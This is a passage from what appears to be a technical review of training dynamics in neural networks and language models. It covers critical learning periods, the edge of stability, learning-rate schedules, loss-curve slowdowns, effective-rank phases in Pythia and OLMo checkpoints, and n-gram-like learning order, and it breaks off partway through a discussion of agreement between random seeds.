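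They interpret the fall as the removal of unneeded connections, but the network's growing confidence may be a simpler explanation. For a yes-or-no question, the total is $p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_w z\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $z$ is its logit. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total falls about ninefold even if the gradient of $z$ stays the same.

The distribution of the Fisher information across layers is more informative. In a network trained on clear images, most of it was in the middle layers. Blurring the images until epoch 100 moved it to the upper layers, where it stayed after the images became clear. When the blur ended earlier, the distribution partly returned to normal. Upside-down images, which did no lasting damage, did not change the distribution. These results support the idea that the blur made the network rely on the wrong layers, but Achille and colleagues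 did not change the distribution directly to test whether accuracy would change too.

### Competition between two pathways

Critical periods can arise even in simple networks. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied a linear network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and added the pathways' outputs together. They prevented one pathway from learning for part of the run.

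Suppose that each pathway consists of two weight matrices, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of a pattern of strength $s$ that pathways A and B have learned. With the same balanced start as in the single linear network, the equations are

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a - b), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = 2b\,(s - a - b)$$

Both pathways respond to the same remaining error, so $a$ and $b$ grow by the same factor and their ratio stays constant. If they start equal, each learns half of the pattern. If $s = 3$, $\tau = 1$, $a = b = 0.001$ at the start, and pathway B is blocked for the first 0.5 units of time, $a$ grows about twentyfold to 0.02 during the block. This hardly affects the loss, but the ratio becomes 20 to 1 and stays there, so pathway A ends up with about 95 per cent of the pattern. If the block comes after the network has learned the pattern, the bracket is zero and nothing changes.

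In pathways with more than two matrices, the larger contribution also grows by a larger factor, so a small lead widens. This agrees with simulations by Kleinman and colleagues, in which a temporary block had stronger effects in deeper networks.

They also trained a network with four matrices in each pathway. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all the patterns. A block in the middle of training affected only the patterns that the network had not yet learned, and a block from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect. In this model, each pattern has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that pattern.

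However, the network as a whole still learns the task, despite what the blocked pathway loses. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the effect to defects that the experimenters put into one half of the network, for which the other half compensates. The model explains how a temporary disturbance can have a permanent effect, but this effect is not the same as the threefold error after blurring. A second experiment by Kleinman and colleagues comes closer to that result. They trained linear networks to fill in missing entries of a table and found that earlier training on some other tables made the final predictions worse, especially in deeper networks.

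### Learning a second language late

People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who stop using their first language rarely forget it completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show either effect. The researchers trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). In the main experiment, they trained a model on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish for six passes, then on the same amount of English for six passes. They trained other models on both languages in alternation from the beginning.

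The models that started English late did about as well in it as the models that had seen both languages throughout, or slightly better. They also rapidly forgot their first language once they stopped seeing it. Neither result changed when Constantinescu and colleagues extended training from 6 to 48 passes through each language, although they ran this test only once per condition.

They could reproduce the human pattern only by making the models less able to change. After training on the first language, they added a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most for that language, a method called elastic weight consolidation. The models then kept part of their first language and learned English less well. A stronger penalty preserved more of the first language but made the models learn English even less well.

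This result refutes the claim that every successful learner develops a critical period simply by learning. It does not contradict the results on blurred images, because a first language is not a degraded version of a second one. In a further test with several first languages, the model learned English grammar better after training on the programming language Java than after training on most of the human languages tested. Early training on different data can therefore be harmless or useful. The image networks likewise recovered from early training on upside-down pictures.

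### Is a high learning rate the cause?

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate as the run goes on. Early disturbances might therefore have lasting effects only because early updates are large, or because later ones are too small to undo the damage.

For changes to the weights and the data order, the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 80, long after the turning points. Frankle and colleagues tested the explanation directly in ResNet-20 and VGG-16. After copying a network at step $k$, they restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained both copies for the full length of a run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those without the restart, so a network that had become stable stayed stable when it was trained at high learning rates again.

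Kwok and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They raised the learning rate over the first 2 per cent of training, and sensitivity dropped most sharply within the first 0.5 per cent. The network was therefore most sensitive when the rate was lowest. Runs changed at step 0 and at 0.5 per cent also go through the same high rates afterwards, so those rates cannot explain why the earlier change has a larger effect.

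The learning rate still affects how unstable a run is. Making the warm-up ten times longer reduced the barriers but did not remove them, even in a wider and shallower network. In the work on sparse networks, lowering ResNet-20's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 made its sparse version stable from the start, but also lowered the full network's accuracy from about 91.7 to 88.8 per cent.

The case of blurred images is less clear. Achille and colleagues normally reduced the learning rate by 3 per cent per epoch, so after 60 epochs it was about 16 per cent of its initial value. A falling rate is not necessary for a critical period, since they also found a longer one with a constant rate. Kleinman and colleagues found one in linear networks that were also trained at a constant rate. But the constant rate for the blurred CIFAR-10 images was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, which may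 have been too low for the network to recover.

The early-phase study by Frankle and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They trained a ResNet-20 on blurred images for 40 epochs, then started normal training afresh with the resulting weights as the starting weights. The blur prepared the network for sparse training about as well as 500 normal iterations did, rather than harming it. However, the architecture and measure of success differed from those used by Achille and colleagues, and 40 epochs is at the lower end of the critical period that Achille and colleagues reported. A clearer test would be to repeat the Achille experiment and raise the learning rate again when the blur ends.

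## How curvature and the learning rate divide a run

Some boundaries between training phases depend on the learning rate, so those phases depend on the optimiser as much as on the task. A fixed rate limits how sharply the loss can curve around the weights, and lowering the rate can make the loss fall quickly even if the network learns almost nothing new. Another boundary comes when networks stop reacting to tiny changes in their weights, but a falling learning rate does not explain that one.

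### The edge of stability

Take a loss with a single weight, $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda x$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, $x$ approaches the minimum. If it is above 2, each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore diverges once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for $\eta = 0.01$. At a curvature of 210, the distance from the minimum grows by 10 per cent per step, or a thousandfold in about 73 steps.

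The loss of a network curves more in some directions than in others, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of networks trained on the full dataset at every step. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, then hovered at or just above that value. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness reached $2/\eta = 200$ and the weights began to swing more and more widely along the sharpest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. It went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches, so training did not diverge. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

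This boundary does well on most of the tests for a phase. Researchers can date it from the sharpness without using the loss, and it appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. It also responds to intervention. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began rising again and levelled off near 300. In runs with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the theoretical limit is different, and the sharpness settled at that limit.

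When a run reaches the boundary depends on the learning rate as well as the task. For many of the networks, runs with different learning rates followed the same path until each reached its own limit. A lower rate has a higher limit, so the run gets further along the path before it becomes unstable.

A sufficiently low learning rate avoids the unstable phase, but training then takes many more steps. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if nothing limited it. Staying below the stability limit would require a rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,600 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

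The exact limit applies only to training on the full dataset. With minibatches, sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, though higher learning rates and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, which classifiers and language models use, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss has less curvature once the predictions are confident.

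### What holds the sharpness near its limit

Cohen and colleagues did not know why training survives at the edge. They suggested that it might resemble an endless series of small "catapults", in which instability throws the weights into a slightly flatter region. An example with two weights shows how this could work. Let the second weight be the curvature itself:

$$L(x, \lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2 - c\lambda$$

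The term $-c\lambda$, with $c$ positive, rewards moving to where the valley is steeper. Gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,\big(c - \tfrac{1}{2}x_t^2\big)$$

While $x$ is small, the curvature rises by about $\eta c$ per step. Once the curvature passes $2/\eta$, $x$ swings more and more widely. By the second equation, the curvature falls when $x^2$ exceeds $2c$. Once it is below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink and the curvature can rise again, so it keeps returning to values near $2/\eta$. A quadratic approximation of the loss leaves out this feedback because it treats the curvature as constant.

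Damian, Nichani and Lee named this kind of feedback self-stabilisation in a 2022 paper. A later approach, central flows, averages out the swings to describe the smooth path through their middle. In the example, the average push on the curvature is $c - \frac{1}{2}\langle x^2\rangle$. When the average of $x^2$ is $2c$, this push is zero and the curvature stays constant. A real network has many other weights, so its loss can keep falling through changes that do not raise the sharpness.

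Proofs cover simple cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. In other well-understood problems, such as factorising a matrix, the final sharpness is often further below $2/\eta$. More recent theoretical work includes *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

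Very high learning rates also affect the start of a run. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on MNIST, again using all the data at every step. At a rate of 10, the distance between copies with almost identical starting weights grew exponentially for about 30 steps, roughly doubling at each step. Kwok and colleagues saw no such growth in their more ordinary runs. The MNIST network reached 90 per cent test accuracy soonest at a rate of about 7.5, near the rate at which almost every starting position led to exponential separation. At such rates, the sharpness later approached $2/\eta$.

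Jiménez-González and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploration and exploitation (steadily improving the current solution). In their usage, the learning rate triggers exploration, which is most visible in the first few dozen steps.

### Falling loss in a river valley

Minibatch noise keeps the weights moving across a valley even when the learning rate is well below the stability limit. Add a random term $\xi_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the gradient in the one-weight example:

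$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t + \eta\,\xi_t$$

The variance $v$ of $x$ stops changing when $v = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2$. Solving for $v$ and multiplying by $\lambda/2$ gives the average loss above the valley floor:

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2 - \eta\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this excess is $0.05\sigma^2$. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.01 lowers it to about $0.0026\sigma^2$, a factor of 19. The drop is almost complete within 30 steps and involves no progress along the valley floor. Apparent late refinement can therefore come entirely from the learning rate schedule.

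*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain an odd loss curve. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls rapidly at the end. The more traditional cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout. The loss is higher than with a cosine schedule during the constant stretch, but it falls steeply during the decay and often ends up lower.

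They picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream faster but also further up the sides. Suppose the river has a slope of 0.02 and the noise has $\sigma = 1$. Each step then lowers the loss at the valley floor by $0.0004\,\eta$. If a run starts on the floor, its average loss after 1,000 steps has changed as follows.

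| Learning rate | Fall along the river | Excess on the valley sides | Net change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | +0.0100 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.0040 | 0.0026 | −0.0014 |
| 0.1 for 900 steps, then 0.01 | 0.0364 | 0.0026 | −0.0338 |

The run at the constant high rate has the highest loss even though it has moved furthest downstream. Lowering the rate for the last 100 steps makes almost all of that progress show up in the loss.

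Wen and colleagues proved that the excess is proportional to the learning rate when the rate is small. Their proof assumes a straight river with no noise along it. Progress downstream depends on the sum of the learning rates, so training still moves a little downstream during the decay.

One test of this theory used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. In the first run, the learning rate stayed constant. Along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss dipped, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley. In a second run, the learning rate decayed from 20 billion tokens onwards, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first checkpoint to the last. Both results fit the theory, but each comes from a single line through the loss landscape of one small model.

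Wen and colleagues also suggest where the steep sides come from. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model has to predict a name from a city. At the best solution, the total curvature for a city is $1 - \sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. This is about 0.02 for a city where 99 per cent of people are called Ken and the rest share one other name, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. Near-certain facts therefore lie along flat directions and uncertain choices along steep ones. The model learned the near-certain names during the constant stretch. Even in this account, it also learned something during the decay, because less jitter in the steep directions made its probabilities for the uncertain names more accurate.

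A run can go through this kind of refinement more than once. Wen and colleagues decayed the learning rate, raised it again and continued from the decayed checkpoint, so a single run produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. For models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the results were comparable to those of separate cosine runs tuned for each length. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a decay therefore partly measures the effect of the schedule. Warmup creates a similar problem at the start of a run, and in the Pythia models it overlaps with the early phases.

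### The slowdown at a constant learning rate

The rate at which loss falls can change even while the learning rate is constant. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. On log-log axes, each loss curve looked like two straight lines joined by a bend at around step 5,000.

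The choice of axes matters because a loss that follows a single power law appears to fall quickly and then slowly on ordinary axes. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line, because each doubling of the training steps cuts the loss by the same percentage. For the smallest model, each doubling cut the loss by about 11% before the bend and 0.9% after it. Larger models reached the bend at a lower loss and improved faster afterwards. The table includes an OLMo model, which other researchers had trained with somewhat different settings.

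| Parameters | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Later cut per doubling | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 2.4% | 2.80 |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 4,600 | 2.64 | 3.6% | 2.03 |

Mircea and colleagues call the slowdown abrupt, which describes the small models better than the large ones. In their fitted curve for the smallest model, the slope goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total change while the step count grows about 2.4-fold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same share of the change takes a 28-fold increase in steps.

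To explain the slowdown, they measured how the loss on each token changed between step $t$ and step $2t$. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change for token $i$, the degree of cancellation is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 2 on another, the net change is 1 out of a total movement of 5. Four fifths of the movement cancels, so $D$ is 0.8. The change in the overall loss equals the average size of the individual changes multiplied by $1 - D$. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it ten times slower. Most of the slowdown therefore came from improvements on some tokens being cancelled by setbacks on others, which Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning.

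They trace the cancellation to the gradients. For a small update, the change in a token's loss is roughly the update multiplied by that token's gradient, summed over the weights. This approximation closely matched the actual changes after the bend. The gradients of different tokens already opposed each other strongly at the start of training, and almost completely by the bend.

Model size affects the two parts of the curve differently. Most of the larger models' advantage at the bend already existed by step 32, when their gradients were larger. The 144-million-parameter model was 0.15 ahead of the 78-million one at step 32 and 0.12 ahead at step 8,192. After the bend, larger models show less cancellation between tokens. Their tokens' gradients oppose each other more when averaged over all weights, but larger models also have more weights on which the tokens largely agree. This may give an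 update more ways to reduce the loss on many tokens at once.

The formula for cancellation is an identity, so it splits the slowdown into parts without explaining why the changes cancel. Some cancellation is inevitable, because the token gradients add up to exactly zero at any minimum of the average loss, even if none of them is zero. The same words often have several possible continuations, and raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the others. Cancellation could therefore be growing because the model is approaching a minimum, in which case a better optimiser could not remove it.

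The timing also depends on how it is measured. When Mircea and colleagues measured changes over a single step on held-out text, cancellation was close to its maximum well before the bend. Tests with other optimisers give the explanation some support, although changing the optimiser changes much more than the opposition between tokens. Replacing AdamW with Muon, an optimiser designed for the matrices in hidden layers, moved the bend from step 5,650 to step 1,569, and cancellation rose earlier too. With AdEMAMix, the bend stayed in place, but there was typically less cancellation afterwards and the loss fell faster.

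Rising curvature, which could make steps overshoot the minimum for some tokens, is an unlikely cause of the bend. The curvature along the direction of the update peaked before the bend and then fell. This does not contradict Cohen and colleagues, who measured curvature along the sharpest direction and trained without minibatches.

The learning-rate schedule accounts for part of the slow phase. A constant learning rate leaves a constant excess loss on the valley sides, which flattens the later part of the loss curve. When Mircea and colleagues repeated their runs with a cosine schedule, the curve still bent, but the 144-million-parameter model's later reduction in loss per doubling rose from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent.

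### Singular values that settle early

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, look for the slowdown in the weights themselves. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions. Dividing them by their sum leaves only their relative sizes. For example, singular values of 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and doubling the matrix does not change these shares.

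In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the shares changed rapidly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. Their change per step then dropped from a peak of about 0.01 to around 0.0001, and the loss fell slowly. The weights kept changing for the rest of the run. Warmup ended at step 250, so its end does not explain the boundary near step 1,000.

The same pattern appeared in a larger GPT-2 model and in LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. It also appeared under sudden-cut, warmup-stable-decay and cosine schedules, with and without weight decay, and with both AdamW and Muon. However, Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the singular values and the weights with their final states, which exaggerates the contrast between the two. The change per step is better evidence. Singular values are never negative, so even quite different sets have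 a high cosine similarity. For example, the similarity between 3, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 1 is 0.93. Weights can have either sign, and two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity near zero.

Their first theorem is that the shares must settle as the weights grow. A step of a given size changes a large matrix proportionally less than a small one, so the shares can change by at most an amount proportional to $\eta/\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the size of the matrix. The proof covers a transformer with one layer, one attention head and a fixed output matrix, trained from small weights using the full dataset at a constant learning rate. It also assumes that the attention matrices grow at every step, that the ratio of their largest to smallest singular values stays bounded, and that gradients stay bounded.

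A second theorem limits how fast the loss can fall once the shares have settled. It assumes that attention gives one token clearly more weight than the others at each position and that the correct answer always has the highest score, so the network already predicts every token correctly and only has to become more confident. A language model with a loss of 4 is far from that state, since it gives the correct token a typical probability of about 2 per cent. Within the theorem, the loss falls more slowly because growing weights make the correct predictions more confident, which shrinks the gradients. The same growth holds the shares in place, but the settled shares do not cause the slowdown.

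The experiments also give little reason to think that the loss falls slowly because the singular values have settled. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, the shares changed even less per step, yet the loss started falling faster. The river valley explains this without reference to singular values. Muon gave smaller changes in the shares and a lower loss than AdamW, while weight decay gave larger changes and also a lower final loss. Zhang and colleagues accept that the quantity does not measure performance and treat it as a sign that the slow regime has begun.

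### Do both explanations describe the same boundary?

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between tokens, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the growing size of the weights. Both explanations could hold in one run, since the first concerns how an update changes the predictions and the second how it changes the matrices. But they seem to describe different moments in training. The singular values settled near step 1,000 in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, while the loss curve bent near step 6,000 in the 144-million-parameter model of Mircea and colleagues. These steps are comparable because both models processed about half a million tokens per step.

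Different learning rates and architectures may explain some of this gap, but the choice of axes probably does too. The fitted curve for the 144-million-parameter model puts its loss at about 4.8 at step 1,000, still on the steep line. On ordinary axes, the loss would already appear to be falling slowly by then, because its fastest drop was over. Zhang and colleagues compare the settling of the singular values with this visible slowing, which a single power law would also show. The bend that Mircea and colleagues measure is a change in the power law itself, so it is the better candidate for a phase boundary.

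Their explanation also accounts for more of the slowdown, because the tenfold effect of cancellation comes from the change in loss itself. But it lacks an intervention aimed at the opposition between tokens. If reducing that opposition delayed the bend while the learning rate and model size stayed the same, the evidence that the opposition causes the bend would be much stronger.

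## What the saved checkpoints of language models show

Researchers would need new training runs to test whether reducing the conflict between tokens moves the slowdown, and few groups can afford many such runs for a large language model. Much of the evidence about phases in pretraining therefore comes from two families of models whose developers published the weights from many points in each run.

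### Pythia and OLMo

Pythia is a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Every model in the main suite read the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, as *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes. The text came from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A full run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. EleutherAI saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps. Sizes up to 410 million parameters also have ten runs with different seeds. OLMo-2, the second generation of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

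Checkpoints can show whether one ability always appears before another. Trott's *How a model got its weights* compares this kind of evidence to milestones in infant development. Researchers can also disable part of a network at each checkpoint and measure the effect. Trott and a co-author studied how Pythia models separate the senses of words such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In every model they tested, the representations began to match human judgements of meaning around step 1,000. At about the same time, some attention heads began attending to the adjective that indicates the word's sense. Disabling these heads had no effect at early checkpoints. At later ones it reduced the match but never removed it entirely, partly because other heads in the larger models served a similar function.

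The Pythia models share a data order and a schedule, which limits what agreement between them can show. A change that comes at the same step in every size could be due to either. The changes a study finds also depend on which checkpoints it uses. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 20 of them from before step 10,000, which is the first 7 per cent of the run. Early changes are therefore easy to date, but the study could easily miss later ones.

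### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's vector for the final token of each text. The model computes its next prediction from this vector. They calculated the effective rank from the entropy of the variance shares. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, which gives about 2.6.

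They also measured how steeply the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest. The variance of the $i$-th largest direction is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With 100 directions, $\alpha = 1$ gives an effective rank of about 40 and $\alpha = 2$ gives about 5.

The loss fell almost continuously, but the effective rank changed direction twice.

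- In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was rising, the effective rank collapsed. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text that ignored its context.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grew to two or three times its size after the collapse.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, which Li and colleagues also call consolidation, it fell again.

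This sequence appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. It did not depend on the number or length of the texts or on the dataset they came from, and it also appeared in intermediate layers. But the larger OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and compression late in its run. Pretraining may therefore have three phases only in runs of a certain length.

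In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a separate model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens, and its effective rank also rose and then fell. The rank peaked at different times in different layers, so a single turning point for the whole network would be an approximation.

Effective rank can fall without a model losing anything. Suppose four directions each have a variance of 1, and the variance of the first then grows to 7. Their shares of the total variance become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops from 4 to 2.6, although the other three directions have not changed.

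A direction can also have a large variance without being important. Li and colleagues deleted some of the directions and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options each.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
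| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

With only the top ten directions, the models did no better than guessing, which would score 0.25. This is not very surprising, since Pythia-1B has 2,048 directions. Removing the top ten made almost no difference, which is more informative. Li and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over the whole spectrum. The result also makes it hard to argue that compression helps on SciQ by concentrating knowledge in the leading directions.

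### Short contexts and long ones

To find out what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "infinity-gram" model. For each token, this model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. The stretches were usually short. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72 per cent had four tokens or fewer.

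Li and colleagues measured memorisation by the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the TriviaQA answers. This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of it, and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ improved throughout both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until the correlation levelled off, and then rose steeply. Li and colleagues infer that the models learn short-range statistics during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression. In the published version of their paper, they suggest that accuracy on TriviaQA improves later because TriviaQA, unlike SciQ, requires long-range context.

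The two tests also differ in format. A model can use partial knowledge to choose among four options on SciQ, but on TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself. This difference alone could make one curve gradual and the other steep. The memorisation peak and the rise in accuracy are not independent either, because both are measured on the same questions. When a model starts giving high probability to correct answers that short contexts do not predict, its accuracy rises and its correlation with short-context counts can fall.

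For each Pythia model with at least 1 billion parameters, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy across checkpoints was between −0.64 and −0.89. But any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction for most of a run will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to an intervention by training three further copies of their model on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data before ordinary pretraining. The copy trained on formal logical derivations had the lowest effective rank during the compression phase. Its average accuracy on 17 language tasks was 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model with no symbolic training. This fits the idea that a compact representation helps, but symbolic data could improve accuracy in many other ways, and each condition had only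 one full run.

### A toy model of the three phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a model small enough to analyse. It turns each input into a feature vector $f$ by a linear map and gives token $i$ the logit $w_i \cdot f$. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss then changes the features and the output weights by

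$$\Delta f = \eta \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, w_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta \sum_{\text{examples}} (y_i - p_i)\, f$$

The features and the output weights each receive updates proportional to the size of the other, as in the linear network of two matrices. Li and colleagues proved that if the two start out balanced, each of their singular values changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so directions that are already strong tend to gain the most. Frequent tokens also contribute more examples to the second sum, so the model learns them first.

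In simulations, the frequent tokens separated first, and the main directions of the features and output weights lined up. The representation then expanded, raising its effective rank, as predictions for these tokens became more confident. Finally, the rare tokens began to separate. There were fewer dimensions than tokens, so the model had to reuse existing directions. The strongest direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

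The compression disappeared when Li and colleagues changed any one of three conditions.

- With equally common tokens, the effective rank only rose.
- With three dimensions for four tokens, it also only rose. Three are enough because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- With squared error instead of cross-entropy, it rose and quickly levelled off.

Language models meet all three conditions. Pythia-1B, for example, has 2,048 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, some of which are far more common than others. But every model in the study met the conditions, so the checkpoints cannot show whether compression would disappear from a real model that didn't meet them. Training a transformer on single characters could test this, since such a model can easily have more dimensions than tokens.

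The proof also assumes that learning from one example does not change the output for any other, which Li and colleagues call unrealistic. This assumption leaves out the interference between tokens that Mircea and colleagues consider the main reason the loss later falls more slowly.

### From word frequencies to longer patterns

The memorisation measure combines contexts of different lengths. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) separated these lengths in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and compared 222 checkpoints from each run with n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts a token by counting how often it follows the previous $n-1$ tokens, so a unigram model uses only the token's overall frequency.

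The transformers resembled the unigram model most closely at around step 1,000. Their similarity to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the text they generated consisted of "the", commas and full stops. At step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the transformers usually wrote coherent but often repetitive sentences.

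Chang and colleagues describe the rest of training as "gradual refinement" of less likely predictions. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and at similar points in all five runs, but much of this is not visible in the average loss.

A model could still be using longer contexts when the similarity peaks. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by giving trained networks artificial data that keep only the simple statistics. For Pythia, they generated text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile. In bigram text, each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

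Pythia's loss on such text first fell and then rose. One would expect this rise when a model begins to use longer contexts, because predictions that suit real sentences are worse for text without long-range structure. Later the loss fell again, below its earlier minimum. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the strange text as it processes more of it. The model has therefore not returned to bigram prediction, although the loss alone would look the same if it had.

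They found a similar order in image classifiers. They adjusted the pixel values of images from one class to match the statistics of another class, but a person could still recognise the original object. Between about step 16 and step 4,096, the networks tended to assign the edited images to the second class, most often at around step 512. Later, the networks relied on more complex features.

Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic as the means and correlations of pixels. A text can be represented as a long list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every possible token at every position. The average of the entry for "the" at position 2, taken across texts, is the frequency of "the" there. The average product of that entry and the entry for "of" at position 1 is the frequency of "of the" at those positions.

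These results show the order in which networks learn patterns, but not why they learn them in that order. Biderman and colleagues point out that networks might learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns may happen to be frequent in natural data. Li and colleagues' toy model also learns frequent tokens first, without any preference for simple rules. Training on data in which a complex pattern is more common than a simple one could help show whether frequency or simplicity explains the order.

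### Agreement between seeds

If all models start by learning word frequencies, runs with different seeds should resemble each other at that point. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. They compared the models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

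$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$. It is zero if the predictions are identical. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens from the Pile, and found four phases.

1. Until about step 16, little changed. All models gave nearly equal probability to every token.
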